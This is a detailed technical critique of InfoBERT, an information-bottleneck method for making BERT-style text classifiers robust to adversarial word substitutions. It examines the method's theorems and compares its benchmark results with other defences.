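Compression favours robust features only if they carry more information about the label per bit stored than fragile ones do. If the fragile cue agreed with the label only 85% of the time, it would carry 0.39 bits of information about the label, and the robust cue would be the better choice. The robust cue could also be the better choice if the fragile one took more space. If storing the fragile cue took two bits, the robust cue would score higher at any $\beta$ above 0.18.

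Korshunova and colleagues built a test problem in which limiting information should make a classifier robust. The sign of one feature always matches the label, while the sign of another matches it 90% of the time and is easier to flip. The first feature's sign is a single bit and is enough for perfect predictions, so an ideal bottleneck would ignore the second feature. The classifier they trained with the method of Alemi and colleagues still relied partly on the second feature, and they could fool it by shifting that feature by 1, so training may not find the ideal solution even when that solution is robust.

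Korshunova and colleagues also tested a problem from earlier work in which one robust feature matches the label 95% of the time and the fragile information is spread across 100 weaker features, each slightly correlated with the correct label. The network can add up the 100 weak features and store only the sign of the total in $T$. This takes one bit and matches the label 99.9% of the time, so it is more accurate than the robust feature. Compression therefore need not favour the robust feature, although Korshunova and colleagues suggest it might be expected to, because the objective counts the bits in $T$ rather than the number of features the network reads. Their bottleneck classifier was more robust than an ordinary one, but only when it drew $T$ at random instead of using the mean, so the noise may have mattered more than the choice of feature.

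The objective also does not control how the encoder represents altered texts, because mutual information is an average over the training distribution, where texts carefully altered by an attacker are extremely rare. The encoder could compress ordinary reviews very well and still give an altered review a completely different representation from the original's.

Adversarial training can supply the missing information about which cues are fragile. Suppose an attacker reverses the fragile cue in half of the training texts so that it always disagrees with the label, and the model can't tell which texts were changed. The cue now agrees with the label only 47.5% of the time and carries about 0.002 bits of information about it, while the robust cue still carries 0.53 bits. Compression would then remove the fragile cue, but only because the altered texts had already made it nearly useless. Wang and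 colleagues also recommend combining their bottleneck with adversarial training.

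## How does InfoBERT train a model?

InfoBERT fine-tunes a pretrained model on the usual classification loss plus two regularisers. One is meant to reduce the information that word embeddings carry about the words, and the other is meant to make the sentence vector depend more on words that are useful and hard to attack. Both regularisers rely on amounts of information that a program can't calculate exactly, so InfoBERT estimates them. The estimate for the embeddings amounts to a penalty on the distances between them, and training can lower this penalty without removing any information.

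### The objective

Wang and colleagues train the model to maximise

$$I(Y;T) + \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{M} I(Z;T_{k_j}) - \beta n\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;T_i).$$

Here $X_i$ is the word piece at position $i$ in a text of $n$ pieces, $T_i$ is its embedding, $T$ is all the embeddings together, and $Y$ is the label. $Z$ is the final vector of the CLS token, which the model uses to classify the text. The numbers $k_1, \dots, k_M$ are the positions of the anchored features, the embeddings that InfoBERT selects as useful and stable. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the strength of the two regularisers, and setting both to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

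Ordinary cross-entropy training optimises the first term, with all the attention layers and the classification head together acting as the predictor $q(y \mid t)$. The $\beta$ term is the bottleneck regulariser, and the $\alpha$ term is the anchored-feature regulariser, which Wang and colleagues call the "Robust Feature regularizer" in their conference abstract.

### Why the bottleneck works word by word

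The standard bottleneck penalises $I(X;T)$, the information that all the embeddings carry about the whole text. This becomes impractical as texts get longer, so InfoBERT treats each position separately. In BERT-large, it therefore works with 1,024 numbers at a time.

This only makes sense at the embedding layer, before attention mixes information from the other words into each vector. Wang and colleagues also applied the bottleneck to the sentence vector, but the word-level version made the model more robust.

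Their Theorem 3.1 justifies the switch by showing that

$$I(X;T) \le \sum_{i=1}^n I(X;T_i) \le n\sum_{i=1}^n I(X_i;T_i).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the embeddings may contain overlapping information, so the sum of their separate contributions is at least as large as the total. For the other inequality, the proof compares how much information each word provides about $T_i$. The word at position $i$ determines $T_i$ completely, so no other word can provide more. Counting that amount for all $n$ words gives the factor $n$. Since the objective subtracts this upper bound, it is a lower bound on the standard bottleneck objective, and increasing it raises the minimum value that the standard objective can have.

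The theorem is correct, but the factor $n$ is unnecessary. Once $X_i$ is known, the rest of the text adds no information about $T_i$, so $I(X;T_i) = I(X_i;T_i)$ and the sum without $n$ is already an upper bound. Suppose a text has two words, each equally likely to be any of 1,024 words, and every word has its own embedding, so each embedding carries 10 bits. If the words are independent, the text carries 20 bits, which equals the sum without $n$, while the theorem's bound is 40. If the second word always repeats the first, the text carries only 10 bits, but the two bounds are still 20 and 40. The extra factor does little harm in practice because a smaller $\beta$ can offset it, and the more detailed formula in the paper's appendix omits it.

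Applying the bottleneck at the embedding layer limits what it can do. It could in principle give "film" and "movie" the same vector, but it can't compress a phrase, or discard a word only where the context makes it irrelevant. Each text also keeps one vector per word piece, so two favourable reviews of different lengths can't share a representation.

### What the bottleneck term computes

InfoBERT estimates $I(X_i;T_i)$ with the CLUB upper bound, which compares how probable an embedding is given its own word with how probable it is given other words. This comparison requires a probability distribution for the embedding, but BERT always assigns the same vector to a given word piece at a given position.

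Wang and colleagues considered two ways to supply a distribution. The first trains an additional network to predict the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and the second assumes a Gaussian centred on BERT's own embedding, with a fixed variance. They chose the second because it gave better results, and they suspect the additional network is difficult to train.

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus the squared distance from the centre times some number $c$, so with the fixed variance the CLUB bound becomes

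$$R = c\,\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{j,k}\lVert t_j - t_k\rVert^2 - \operatorname{mean}_k\lVert t'_k - t_k\rVert^2\Big).$$

The vector $t'_k$ is a sample from the Gaussian around $t_k$, and $c$ is one divided by twice the variance. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\beta R$. The corresponding formula in the appendix (equation 11) sums over $N$ items but divides by $n$, which is probably a misprint, since CLUB uses an average.

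Wang and colleagues have released their code. In their appendix, they allow three choices for $t'_k$: the embedding plus Gaussian noise, an adversarial version of the embedding, or the embedding itself. They don't specify there which one they used for the main results.

If $t'_k$ is the embedding itself, the second mean is zero and $R$ is proportional to the mean squared distance between embeddings. For three two-dimensional embeddings at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), the squared distances between them are 9, 16 and 25. Each distance counts twice among the nine ordered pairs, and a point's distance from itself is zero, so the mean is $100/9 \approx 11.1$. This is twice the mean squared distance from the centre of the three points, which is 5.56. The same relation holds for any set of points, so the regulariser penalises the variance of the embeddings.

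Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking all the embeddings. If all three embeddings move halfway towards (0, 0), the mean squared distance falls from 11.1 to 2.8. But they remain distinct, so each one still identifies its word. If the three words are equally likely, the embeddings carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits both before and after the move. Later layers can also compensate for the shrinkage by using larger weights.

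Adding Gaussian noise to $t'_k$ doesn't change this. The average squared distance between $t'_k$ and $t_k$ depends only on the noise's fixed variance, so it adds a constant that training can't change. In the appendix formula, the classifier still receives the embedding without noise. By contrast, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues is random. If the classifier received vectors with noise of fixed variance, bringing the embeddings closer together would make the words harder to tell apart.

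$R$ is a valid but loose upper bound on the information in such a noisy version. With a variance of 1, $R$ is 5.56 nats (8.0 bits) for the original three points, while the noisy embeddings can carry at most 1.58 bits about which of three words they represent. Cheng and colleagues' guarantees for approximate distributions depend on a good approximation, and a Gaussian with a fixed width is a poor one for BERT's actual embedding, which has no spread.

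### What happens with an adversarial sample

The squared distance between the adversarial vector $t'_k$ and the original vector $t_k$ enters $R$ with a minus sign, so the penalty, strangely, falls as the two vectors get further apart.

In the three-point example with $c = 1$, adversarial vectors at a distance of 1 reduce $R$ from 11.1 to 10.1, and those at a distance of 2 reduce it to 7.1. Beyond a distance of about 3.3, $R$ is negative, which mutual information can never be. The formula stops being a bound because an attacker's vector isn't a random sample from the assumed Gaussian.

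The effect on training depends on how the program obtains $t'_k$. If it adds a perturbation of fixed length to the embedding, the distance is constant and has no effect. If $t'_k$ is the embedding of a substitute word, training pushes the original word and its substitute apart. A defence against synonym swaps should presumably do the reverse, as SMART does when it penalises differences between a model's outputs for original and perturbed embeddings.

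Without adversarial samples, the distance penalty might still improve robustness. If the later layers stay the same, bringing all the embeddings closer together means that swapping one word for another changes the model's input less. But the penalty doesn't distinguish synonyms from other words. It pulls "good" towards "bad" as well as towards "great", and because it uses squared distances, it pulls hardest on the words that are furthest apart.

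### Selecting the anchored words

The anchored-feature regulariser needs to decide which words the sentence vector should rely on. Wang and colleagues make this choice anew for each training text with a short procedure, Algorithm 1:

1. Run the text through the model and compute the classification loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding.
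3. Sort the words by the length of their gradients, from shortest to longest.
4. Keep the words whose ranks fall between a lower and an upper threshold.

In symbols, the gradient for word $i$ is

$$g_i = \nabla_{\delta_i}\,\ell\big(q(t + \delta),\, y\big)\Big|_{\delta = 0},$$

where $\delta_i$ is a small change to the embedding of word $i$ and $\ell$ is the classification loss. This is the start of a projected gradient descent attack, which would next move the embeddings along the gradient. InfoBERT stops before that step because it only needs the ranking, so the selection costs much less than a multi-step method such as FreeLB.

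A long gradient means that a small change to the embedding can raise the loss a lot, so Wang and colleagues treat the word as non-robust. A short gradient suggests that the word hardly affects the prediction, as is usual for punctuation and words such as "the". The anchors are the words with gradients of intermediate length.

For inference tasks, the thresholds are 50% and 90%. In a text of ten word pieces, InfoBERT discards the four least sensitive and the single most sensitive, and keeps the other five. For question answering, the thresholds are 75% and 95%, so in a text of 20 pieces it discards the 14 least sensitive and the single most sensitive. The procedure therefore mostly removes words that the model barely uses. On SNLI, TextFooler changed 18.5% of the words on average to fool BERT, so the anchors probably include some words that an attacker would choose.

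Gradient length also can't distinguish a fragile cue from an important word. In a review that calls a film "joyless", that word may have the longest gradient because it determines the label. InfoBERT would then exclude it from the anchors, even though a good sentiment classifier should rely on it.

The paper gives two examples, each a pair of sentences. The first pair is "Two woman, both sitting near a pile of poker chips, are playing cards" and "Two woman playing poker." The procedure mainly selected "Two", "playing", "cards" and "poker" as anchors. In the second pair, the first sentence describes people upside down on a roller coaster and the second puts them on an amusement park ride. The anchors included "people", "roller", "park" and "ride".

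These choices are sensible because the words connect the two sentences. But the examples don't show that these words are hard to attack, since an attacker would probably target "playing" and "poker" too.

### Linking the anchors to the sentence vector

InfoBERT then increases the information that the anchors share with the sentence vector $Z$, using InfoNCE as the estimate. A small network with two fully connected layers and 300 hidden units gives each pair of word embedding and sentence vector a score $g(t, z)$. Training raises

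$$g(t_i, z) - \log\sum_{t'} e^{g(t', z)},$$

where $t_i$ is an anchored word and the $t'$ are negatives. The gradient passes through the scores into the rest of the model, so training changes $Z$ as well as the scoring network.

Wang and colleagues replace the random negatives in the original InfoNCE with the words that Algorithm 1 rejected. Training then pushes $Z$ towards the anchors and away from the fragile and irrelevant words.

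This makes the result a poor estimate of mutual information. Suppose the anchors were always nouns and verbs, and the rejected words were always punctuation and words such as "the". The scoring network could learn to tell the two groups apart from the embeddings alone. It would then score perfectly even if $Z$ contained no information about the text, so training could maximise the regulariser without improving $Z$. In real texts the same word may be an anchor in one text and rejected in another, which makes the shortcut less reliable, but it probably still accounts for some of the score. The printed formula also leaves the anchored word itself out of the sum, so the score has no upper limit, whereas the standard InfoNCE bound cannot exceed $\log N$ for $N$ candidates.

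### The settings

Wang and colleagues applied InfoBERT to BERT-large and RoBERTa-large for inference, and to RoBERTa-large for question answering. They used these settings:

| Setting | Inference | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck weight $\beta$ | 0.05 (RoBERTa), 0.001 (BERT) | 0.00005 |
| Anchored-feature weight $\alpha$ | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Ranks of the anchored words | 50% to 90% | 75% to 95% |
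| Passes through the training data | 3 | 2 |
| Texts per update | 256 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| Maximum text length in pieces | 128 | 384 |

Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying a range of values. They think question answering needs a much smaller $\beta$ because the model must mark the exact words of an answer, so it depends more on individual embeddings. The appendix isn't entirely consistent about the best $\beta$ for BERT. In a test of the bottleneck regulariser alone on natural language inference, they give 0.05 as the best value, 50 times their main setting.

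The size of the distance penalty depends on the scale of a model's embeddings and on the assumed variance, so the same $\beta$ can constrain one model much more than another. These weights therefore can't be interpreted as a penalty per bit of information.

InfoBERT can also be combined with adversarial training, for which Wang and colleagues used FreeLB with three search steps and limited the perturbations to a length of 0.2 or 0.3. With or without adversarial training, the regularisers operate only during training, so the trained model has the same structure as an ordinary BERT or RoBERTa classifier and takes no longer to run.

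### The robustness theorem

The main theoretical argument for InfoBERT is Theorem 3.2, which concerns the gap between clean and adversarial performance. Let $X'$ be an adversarial text and $T'$ its embeddings. The theorem states that

$$\begin{aligned}|I(Y;T) - I(Y;T')| \le B_0 &+ \sum_{i=1}^n \Big(B_1|\mathcal{T}|^{1/2} I(X_i;T_i)^{1/2} + B_2|\mathcal{T}|^{3/4} I(X_i;T_i)^{1/4}\Big)\\ &+ \sum_{i=1}^n \Big(B_3|\mathcal{T}|^{1/2} I(X'_i;T'_i)^{1/2} + B_4|\mathcal{T}|^{3/4} I(X'_i;T'_i)^{1/4}\Big),\end{aligned}$$

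where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of possible representations and the $B$s are constants. On the poster for their paper, Wang and colleagues summarise the result as a gap that narrows when $I(X_i;T_i)$ decreases. They add that adversarial training combined with the bottleneck can also reduce $I(X'_i;T'_i)$, the information about the altered words.

But training can hardly change either quantity. The theorem assumes a deterministic embedding, for which $I(X_i;T_i)$ is the entropy of the embedding. If every word piece has its own vector, this equals the entropy of the word piece, which depends on the language and not on the model. With a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, it is at most 14.9 bits.

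Training could lower it only by giving two pieces exactly the same vector. Gradient-based training is very unlikely to make all 1,024 numbers match, and merging two pieces that each occur with a probability of 0.001 would save only 0.002 bits.

The problem affects deterministic networks in general. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that for continuous inputs and many common network designs, the bottleneck objective is infinite for almost every choice of weights. In other cases it can be piecewise constant, so small changes to the weights don't affect it and its gradient can't guide training. InfoBERT's distance penalty has a useful gradient only because it assumes a Gaussian spread that the theorem rules out.

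### Does the theorem measure the right gap?

$I(Y;T)$ and $I(Y;T')$ measure what an ideal classifier could learn from the embeddings of clean and adversarial text. Wang and colleagues interpret them as the model's performance on that text, but the actual classifier may do much worse than the ideal one.

Suppose a sentiment task has equally many positive and negative reviews, and people can always tell which is which, even after an attack. If the embeddings keep all words distinct, then $T$ and $T'$ both carry the full 1 bit of information about the label, so the gap in the theorem is zero. Yet the classifier's accuracy could fall from 100% to 0%, because it misclassifies the altered text even though the information about the label is still there. A valid adversarial example by definition keeps its correct label for a human reader, so this is what normally happens in a successful attack.

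### How loose is the bound?

The constants come from the proof in the appendix. The central one is

$$B = \frac{4\sqrt{2\ln 2}}{\min_x p(x)},$$

where $\min_x p(x)$ is the probability of the rarest text. From it, the proof obtains $B_1 = \sqrt{n}\,B\ln(1/B)$ and $B_2 = n^{1/4}B$, and it defines $B_3$ and $B_4$ in the same way for adversarial texts.

The numerator is about 4.71 and a probability can't exceed 1, so $B$ is always greater than 1 and $\ln(1/B)$ is always negative. $B_1$ and $B_3$ are therefore negative too. At several points the proof multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing its direction, so the printed bound is incorrect.

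A simple case shows the error. Suppose every text is a single word piece, all 30,000 pieces are equally likely, and each has its own embedding. $B$ is then about 141,000. The $B_1$ term is about −930 million nats and the $B_2$ term about +580 million, for a total of −350 million. If the altered words are also spread evenly over the vocabulary, the $B_3$ and $B_4$ terms add another −350 million. $B_0$ contributes at most 10.3. The upper limit on the gap is therefore negative, but the gap is an absolute value and can't be negative.

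Removing the negative terms fixes the bound, and the corrected bound falls as the information falls, but it is extremely loose. In the same example it exceeds 1.1 billion nats, while the gap can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is 1.1 nats for an inference task with three labels. The bound is far looser for longer texts, because $|\mathcal{T}|$ counts representations of whole texts, not single words. With ten pieces per text, there could be up to $30{,}000^{10}$ representations, or about $6 \times 10^{44}$.

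Even $B_0$ alone usually exceeds the largest possible gap. It is the logarithm of the greatest number of adversarial versions that any one text has within the allowed distance, so with three labels, it exceeds that gap once a single text has four such versions. Compression can't reduce $B_0$ because it doesn't depend on $I(X_i;T_i)$.

*Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, uses much of the same mathematics to bound the error from estimating mutual information on a sample of $m$ examples, a problem to which the mathematics is better suited. Both proofs use a measure of how much the probability of each representation varies across inputs. In the earlier bound, a factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$ multiplies this variation, so the error shrinks as the sample grows. InfoBERT's proof has a constant instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$, because more data doesn't bring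 adversarial texts closer to ordinary ones.

A related bound by Shamir and colleagues can be quite tight. With a million examples, two labels and a fixed representation that takes two possible values, the error in $I(Y;T)$ is at most about 0.16 nats with 95% confidence.

There is also a much simpler way to connect the performance gap to compression. Embeddings can't carry more information about the label than about the text, so

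$$|I(Y;T) - I(Y;T')| \le \max\big(I(X;T),\, I(X';T')\big).$$

This bound needs none of the constants. It supports the theorem's general claim that removing enough information must close the gap, but the gap closes because embeddings with almost no information about the text are useless for predicting the label, whether or not anyone has altered the text. For the one-word example, the bound is 10.3 nats, which is above the largest possible gap, so even this much tighter bound doesn't guarantee robustness at the amounts of information that BERT's embeddings carry.

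## How much robustness does InfoBERT add?

InfoBERT makes BERT-style models somewhat harder to attack, but the gain is much smaller than the largest figures in its own paper. Those figures come from altered texts that had already fooled an ordinary BERT, and almost any retrained model would do better on them. When other researchers attacked InfoBERT directly with TextFooler, its accuracy was usually 2 to 13 percentage points higher than an undefended model's. It usually did no better than FreeLB, the adversarial training method often used with it.

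### ANLI

Wang and colleagues first trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large only on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. The table gives accuracy on each of ANLI's three rounds.

| Model | Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 21.8% | 28.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |
| BERT | InfoBERT | 26.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 28.7% |
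| BERT | FreeLB | 22.2% | 28.5% | 30.8% | 27.4% |
| BERT | InfoBERT and FreeLB | 25.9% | 28.1% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 49.2% | 27.6% | 24.8% | 33.2% |
| RoBERTa | InfoBERT | 47.3% | 31.2% | 31.1% | 36.2% |
| RoBERTa | FreeLB | 48.1% | 30.4% | 26.3% | 34.4% |
| RoBERTa | InfoBERT and FreeLB | 50.0% | 30.6% | 29.3% | 36.2% |

InfoBERT added 2.2 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so BERT stayed below chance and RoBERTa rose slightly above it. With 3,200 test examples, the margin of sampling error on the difference between two such scores is about ±2.3 points, so BERT's gain could be luck. The paper gives one score per model and doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

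Each model improved most on examples that people had written to fool the same type of model. BERT gained 4.6 points in the first round, which targeted BERT, but only 1.4 and 1.0 in the later two. RoBERTa lost 1.9 points in the first round but gained 3.6 and 6.3 in the later two, which targeted RoBERTa.

Training a model again has a similar effect. The BERT-large that the ANLI writers attacked scores 0% on the first round, because that round consists of its errors. Wang and colleagues trained another BERT-large on the same two datasets with no defence, and it scored 21.8%. On this round, retraining therefore raised the score by more than four times as much as InfoBERT did.

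Wang and colleagues expected from Theorem 3.2 that combining InfoBERT with adversarial training would add more robustness. In these tests, the combination did no better than InfoBERT alone with RoBERTa and slightly worse with BERT.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues added ANLI's own training examples and another inference dataset, FeverNLI, to the training data. This helped far more than any defence, raising ordinary RoBERTa's score by over 20 points. InfoBERT then scored 57.3%, or 58.3% with FreeLB. The paper gives ordinary RoBERTa's overall score as 53.7%, but its scores on the three rounds (73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%) average 55.0% when weighted by the number of examples. The other overall scores match their round scores, so InfoBERT's gain here is probably 2.3 points, not 3.6. SMART and ALUM scored 57.1% and 57.0%, figures that Wang and colleagues copied from the original papers.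 InfoBERT with FreeLB leads SMART by 1.2 points, which is well within sampling error.

### Texts that TextFooler made earlier

The paper's most striking results come from TextFooler. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples each from SNLI and MNLI, ran TextFooler against ordinary BERT-large and RoBERTa-large models, and then tested every model on those altered texts. The table omits a second MNLI test set, on which the results were similar.

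| Model | Training | SNLI, made against BERT | SNLI, made against RoBERTa | MNLI, made against BERT | MNLI, made against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 0.0% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| BERT | InfoBERT | 36.7% | 45.4% | 43.5% | 57.2% |
| BERT | FreeLB | 46.6% | 50.5% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| BERT | InfoBERT and FreeLB | 50.8% | 52.6% | 61.3% | 65.6% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 56.6% | 19.4% | 68.1% | 24.9% |
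| RoBERTa | InfoBERT | 59.8% | 42.5% | 69.8% | 50.3% |
| RoBERTa | FreeLB | 60.4% | 41.2% | 70.3% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa | InfoBERT and FreeLB | 62.3% | 43.4% | 73.2% | 56.9% |

InfoBERT raised BERT's accuracy from 0.0% to 36.7% on the SNLI texts that TextFooler generated to fool BERT. On the texts generated to fool RoBERTa, it raised BERT's accuracy only from 44.9% to 45.4%. A defence that made BERT much less sensitive to synonyms in general should produce a large gain on both sets.

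Ordinary BERT scores 0.0% on the first set, evidently because the set contains only successful attacks on that model. TextFooler stops as soon as it finds a replacement that changes the label, so many of the texts lie just on the wrong side of BERT's decision boundary. Any retraining moves the boundary a little and puts some of these texts back on the right side.

Testing a second ordinary BERT, trained from a different random starting point, would show how much of the improvement comes from InfoBERT. The paper doesn't include this test, but Wang and colleagues ran a similar one for AdvGLUE. They trained a new BERT-large with a different random seed, and it correctly classified an average of 42.0% of the TextFooler texts in AdvGLUE, all of which had fooled an earlier BERT and two RoBERTa systems. Most AdvGLUE tasks have only two labels, so lucky guesses are more likely than on SNLI. Even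 so, much of the rise from 0.0% to 36.7% could have happened without InfoBERT.

Like scores on any fixed set of examples, these scores also don't measure how many new mistakes TextFooler would find by querying the defended model, because it would then choose different words.

The fairer comparison uses texts made to fool the other kind of model. On these, InfoBERT's gains are 0.2 to 3.2 points across SNLI and the two MNLI sets, and FreeLB alone beats InfoBERT alone in all six comparisons. Adding InfoBERT to FreeLB helps every time, by 1.0 to 4.4 points. Individual gains of that size are mostly within sampling error, but six gains in the same direction suggest that the regularisers have some effect.

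Some of the texts are also poor tests. Wang and colleagues point to a hypothesis in which TextFooler replaced "stand" with "position", removing the information needed to judge it. One of the examples they list as valid also looks doubtful. Its premise describes a young boy playing in sandy water, and TextFooler changed the hypothesis from "There is a boy in the water" to "There is a man in the water". The model changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, which many people would consider correct.

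InfoBERT barely changed BERT's accuracy on unaltered text, which rose from 91.3% to 91.7% on SNLI and fell from 86.7% to 86.2% on MNLI.

### Adversarial SQuAD

The question-answering results are the best evidence in the InfoBERT paper because the distracting sentences in adversarial SQuAD date from 2017, before BERT existed, so nobody selected them to fool RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on ordinary SQuAD and measured F1, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares some words with the correct one. The AddOneSent version of the test adds one distracting sentence without choosing the most damaging one.

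| Training | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| InfoBERT | 93.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
| FreeLB | 93.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| ALUM | not given | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| InfoBERT and FreeLB | 93.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |

InfoBERT recovered 5.6 of the roughly 20 points that RoBERTa lost to AddSent's distractors, and it beat both adversarial training methods. Adding FreeLB made it slightly worse.

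Wang and colleagues may have chosen the bottleneck weight $\beta$ by its score on the adversarial test questions, which would inflate the result. They plotted F1 on both ordinary and adversarial questions for a range of values, and mention no separate set of adversarial questions for tuning. But the value they chose, 0.00005, also gave the best score on ordinary questions, so they could have picked it without looking at the adversarial ones.

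The distractors are whole added sentences, so this result doesn't show that InfoBERT resists synonym substitution. The result may reflect a better ability to identify which words matter to a question.

### What each regulariser contributes

Wang and colleagues also trained BERT with one regulariser at a time and tested it on ANLI:

| Regularisers | Ordinary training | With FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.5% | 27.7% |
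| Bottleneck only | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| Anchored features only | 28.0% | 30.3% |
| Both | 29.2% | 30.9% |

The bottleneck alone added 1.2 points, or about 38 more correct answers out of 3,200, which is within sampling error. The anchored-feature regulariser added slightly more.

The bottom row makes the combination look better than it was. In the main results, 26.5% is ordinary BERT's test score, but 29.2% and 30.9% are scores on ANLI's development set, which Wang and colleagues used to select their models. The corresponding test scores are 28.7% and 28.2%. With FreeLB, the two regularisers appear to add 3.2 points in the table, but they add 0.8 on the test set.

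For RoBERTa, the bottleneck alone raised accuracy from 33.2% to 33.9%, less than a quarter of InfoBERT's full gain of 3.0 points. Applying the bottleneck to the sentence vector instead of the embeddings made little difference in that test (33.8%), but when the training data included ANLI examples, it lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 55.1%.

The version that trains an additional network to estimate the embeddings' distribution did worse. It scored 27.1% with BERT on ANLI and reduced accuracy on ordinary MNLI from 86.7% to 83.1%. The simpler version that InfoBERT uses reduced MNLI accuracy only to 85.9%.

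### Direct attacks on AG News and IMDB

Li and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2021. They trained BERT with each of eleven defences, then used TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack to query and attack each resulting model on 1,000 texts per dataset.

All attackers faced the same limits on similarity, candidate words and queries, and could change up to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.

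Li and colleagues also kept the attacker's synonym list from the defenders, which lowers the accuracy of methods that train on synonyms. With the list, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, and DNE's from 28.7% to 44.9%. InfoBERT and FreeLB use no list, so this rule doesn't affect them.

The three numbers in each group are accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. MixADA trains on blends of original and altered texts.

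| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1 / 23.5 / 27.2 | 92.1% | 10.3 / 5.3 / 5.8 |
| Added adversarial texts | 94.4% | 38.6 / 43.3 / 42.9 | 91.9% | 19.0 / 16.1 / 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5 / 36.4 / 39.1 | 91.9% | 19.0 / 11.5 / 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8 / 26.7 / 39.4 | 93.2% | 26.0 / 18.9 / 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6 / 32.9 / 43.9 | 93.0% | 29.4 / 22.9 / 21.7 |
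| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0 / 34.2 / 45.0 | 93.0% | 28.2 / 22.8 / 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8 / 36.3 / 42.4 | 92.0% | 19.2 / 12.7 / 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7 / 28.2 / 42.4 | 90.4% | 28.0 / 26.5 / 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2 / 37.0 / 32.7 | 87.8% | 19.4 / 14.1 / 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8 / 41.2 / 39.3 | 91.5% | 39.5 / 40.0 / 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9 / 45.0 / 49.5 | 92.3% | 22.0 / 18.0 / 36.0 |
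| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5 / 55.9 / 41.8 | 93.2% | 45.3 / 42.9 / 39.9 |

Compared with no defence, InfoBERT raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks by 12.7 points on AG News and 8.9 points on IMDB. These gains are too large to be sampling error. InfoBERT also tied for the highest clean accuracy on AG News.

The comparison with FreeLB is less favourable to InfoBERT. Li and colleagues class InfoBERT among the methods that add perturbations of limited size to the embeddings, so they probably ran it with adversarial training. If so, the difference between InfoBERT and FreeLB is a rough measure of what the two information regularisers contribute. On AG News, InfoBERT scores 0.2 points higher than FreeLB under TextFooler and 3.4 higher under TextBugger, but 1.5 lower under BERT-Attack. On IMDB, it scores about 10 points lower under all three attacks.

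The length of the reviews may explain this. InfoBERT's distance penalty adds up over all the word pieces in a text, so the same $\beta$ could affect a 208-word review much more strongly than a 44-word news item. Wang and colleagues chose InfoBERT's settings for sentence pairs and questions with passages, and did not test it on sentiment tasks.

FreeLB++ uses no information regularisers, yet it did much better than both. It searched for longer, taking 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. In a separate experiment on AG News, Li and colleagues raised FreeLB's limit on the size of the perturbation from 0.01 to 1. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB and from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD.

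A high limit on perturbation size makes no difference if the search is too short to reach it. Wang and Lin also set the limit at 1 in their 2025 benchmark, which found little benefit from PGD and FreeLB. But they took five steps of 0.03 from a starting perturbation of 0.05, so the total could hardly exceed 0.2. InfoBERT's experiments with FreeLB limited perturbations to 0.2 or 0.3. A version of InfoBERT with a longer search might do much better, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

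FreeLB++ isn't the best under every attack. Against BERT-Attack on AG News, it scored 41.8%, slightly below InfoBERT's 42.4% and well below RanMASK's 49.5%. In the same test, FreeLB's score varied only between 40.0% and 43.6% across perturbation sizes.

### Why another team reports 65%

Zhang and colleagues, who developed a rival bottleneck method, report 65.0% for InfoBERT under TextFooler on AG News, more than twice the 31.8% that Li and colleagues found. Both teams used BERT and attacked 1,000 texts. The table compares their results for the methods both tested.

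| Test | No defence | PGD | FreeLB | TA-VAT | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, Li and colleagues | 19.1% | 24.8% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| AG News, Zhang and colleagues | 9.1% | 59.0% | 13.6% | 56.7% | 65.0% |
| IMDB, Li and colleagues | 10.3% | 26.0% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| IMDB, Zhang and colleagues | 0.8% | 35.7% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 32.2% |

Different attack limits are part of the reason. On AG News, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change 15% of the words, half as many as Li and colleagues did. This should make every model look more robust, yet their undefended BERT and FreeLB did worse. On IMDB they allowed more changes, 15% instead of 10%, and InfoBERT still did better than in the earlier test. Other attack settings could explain lower scores for every method, but not lower scores for some and much higher scores for others.

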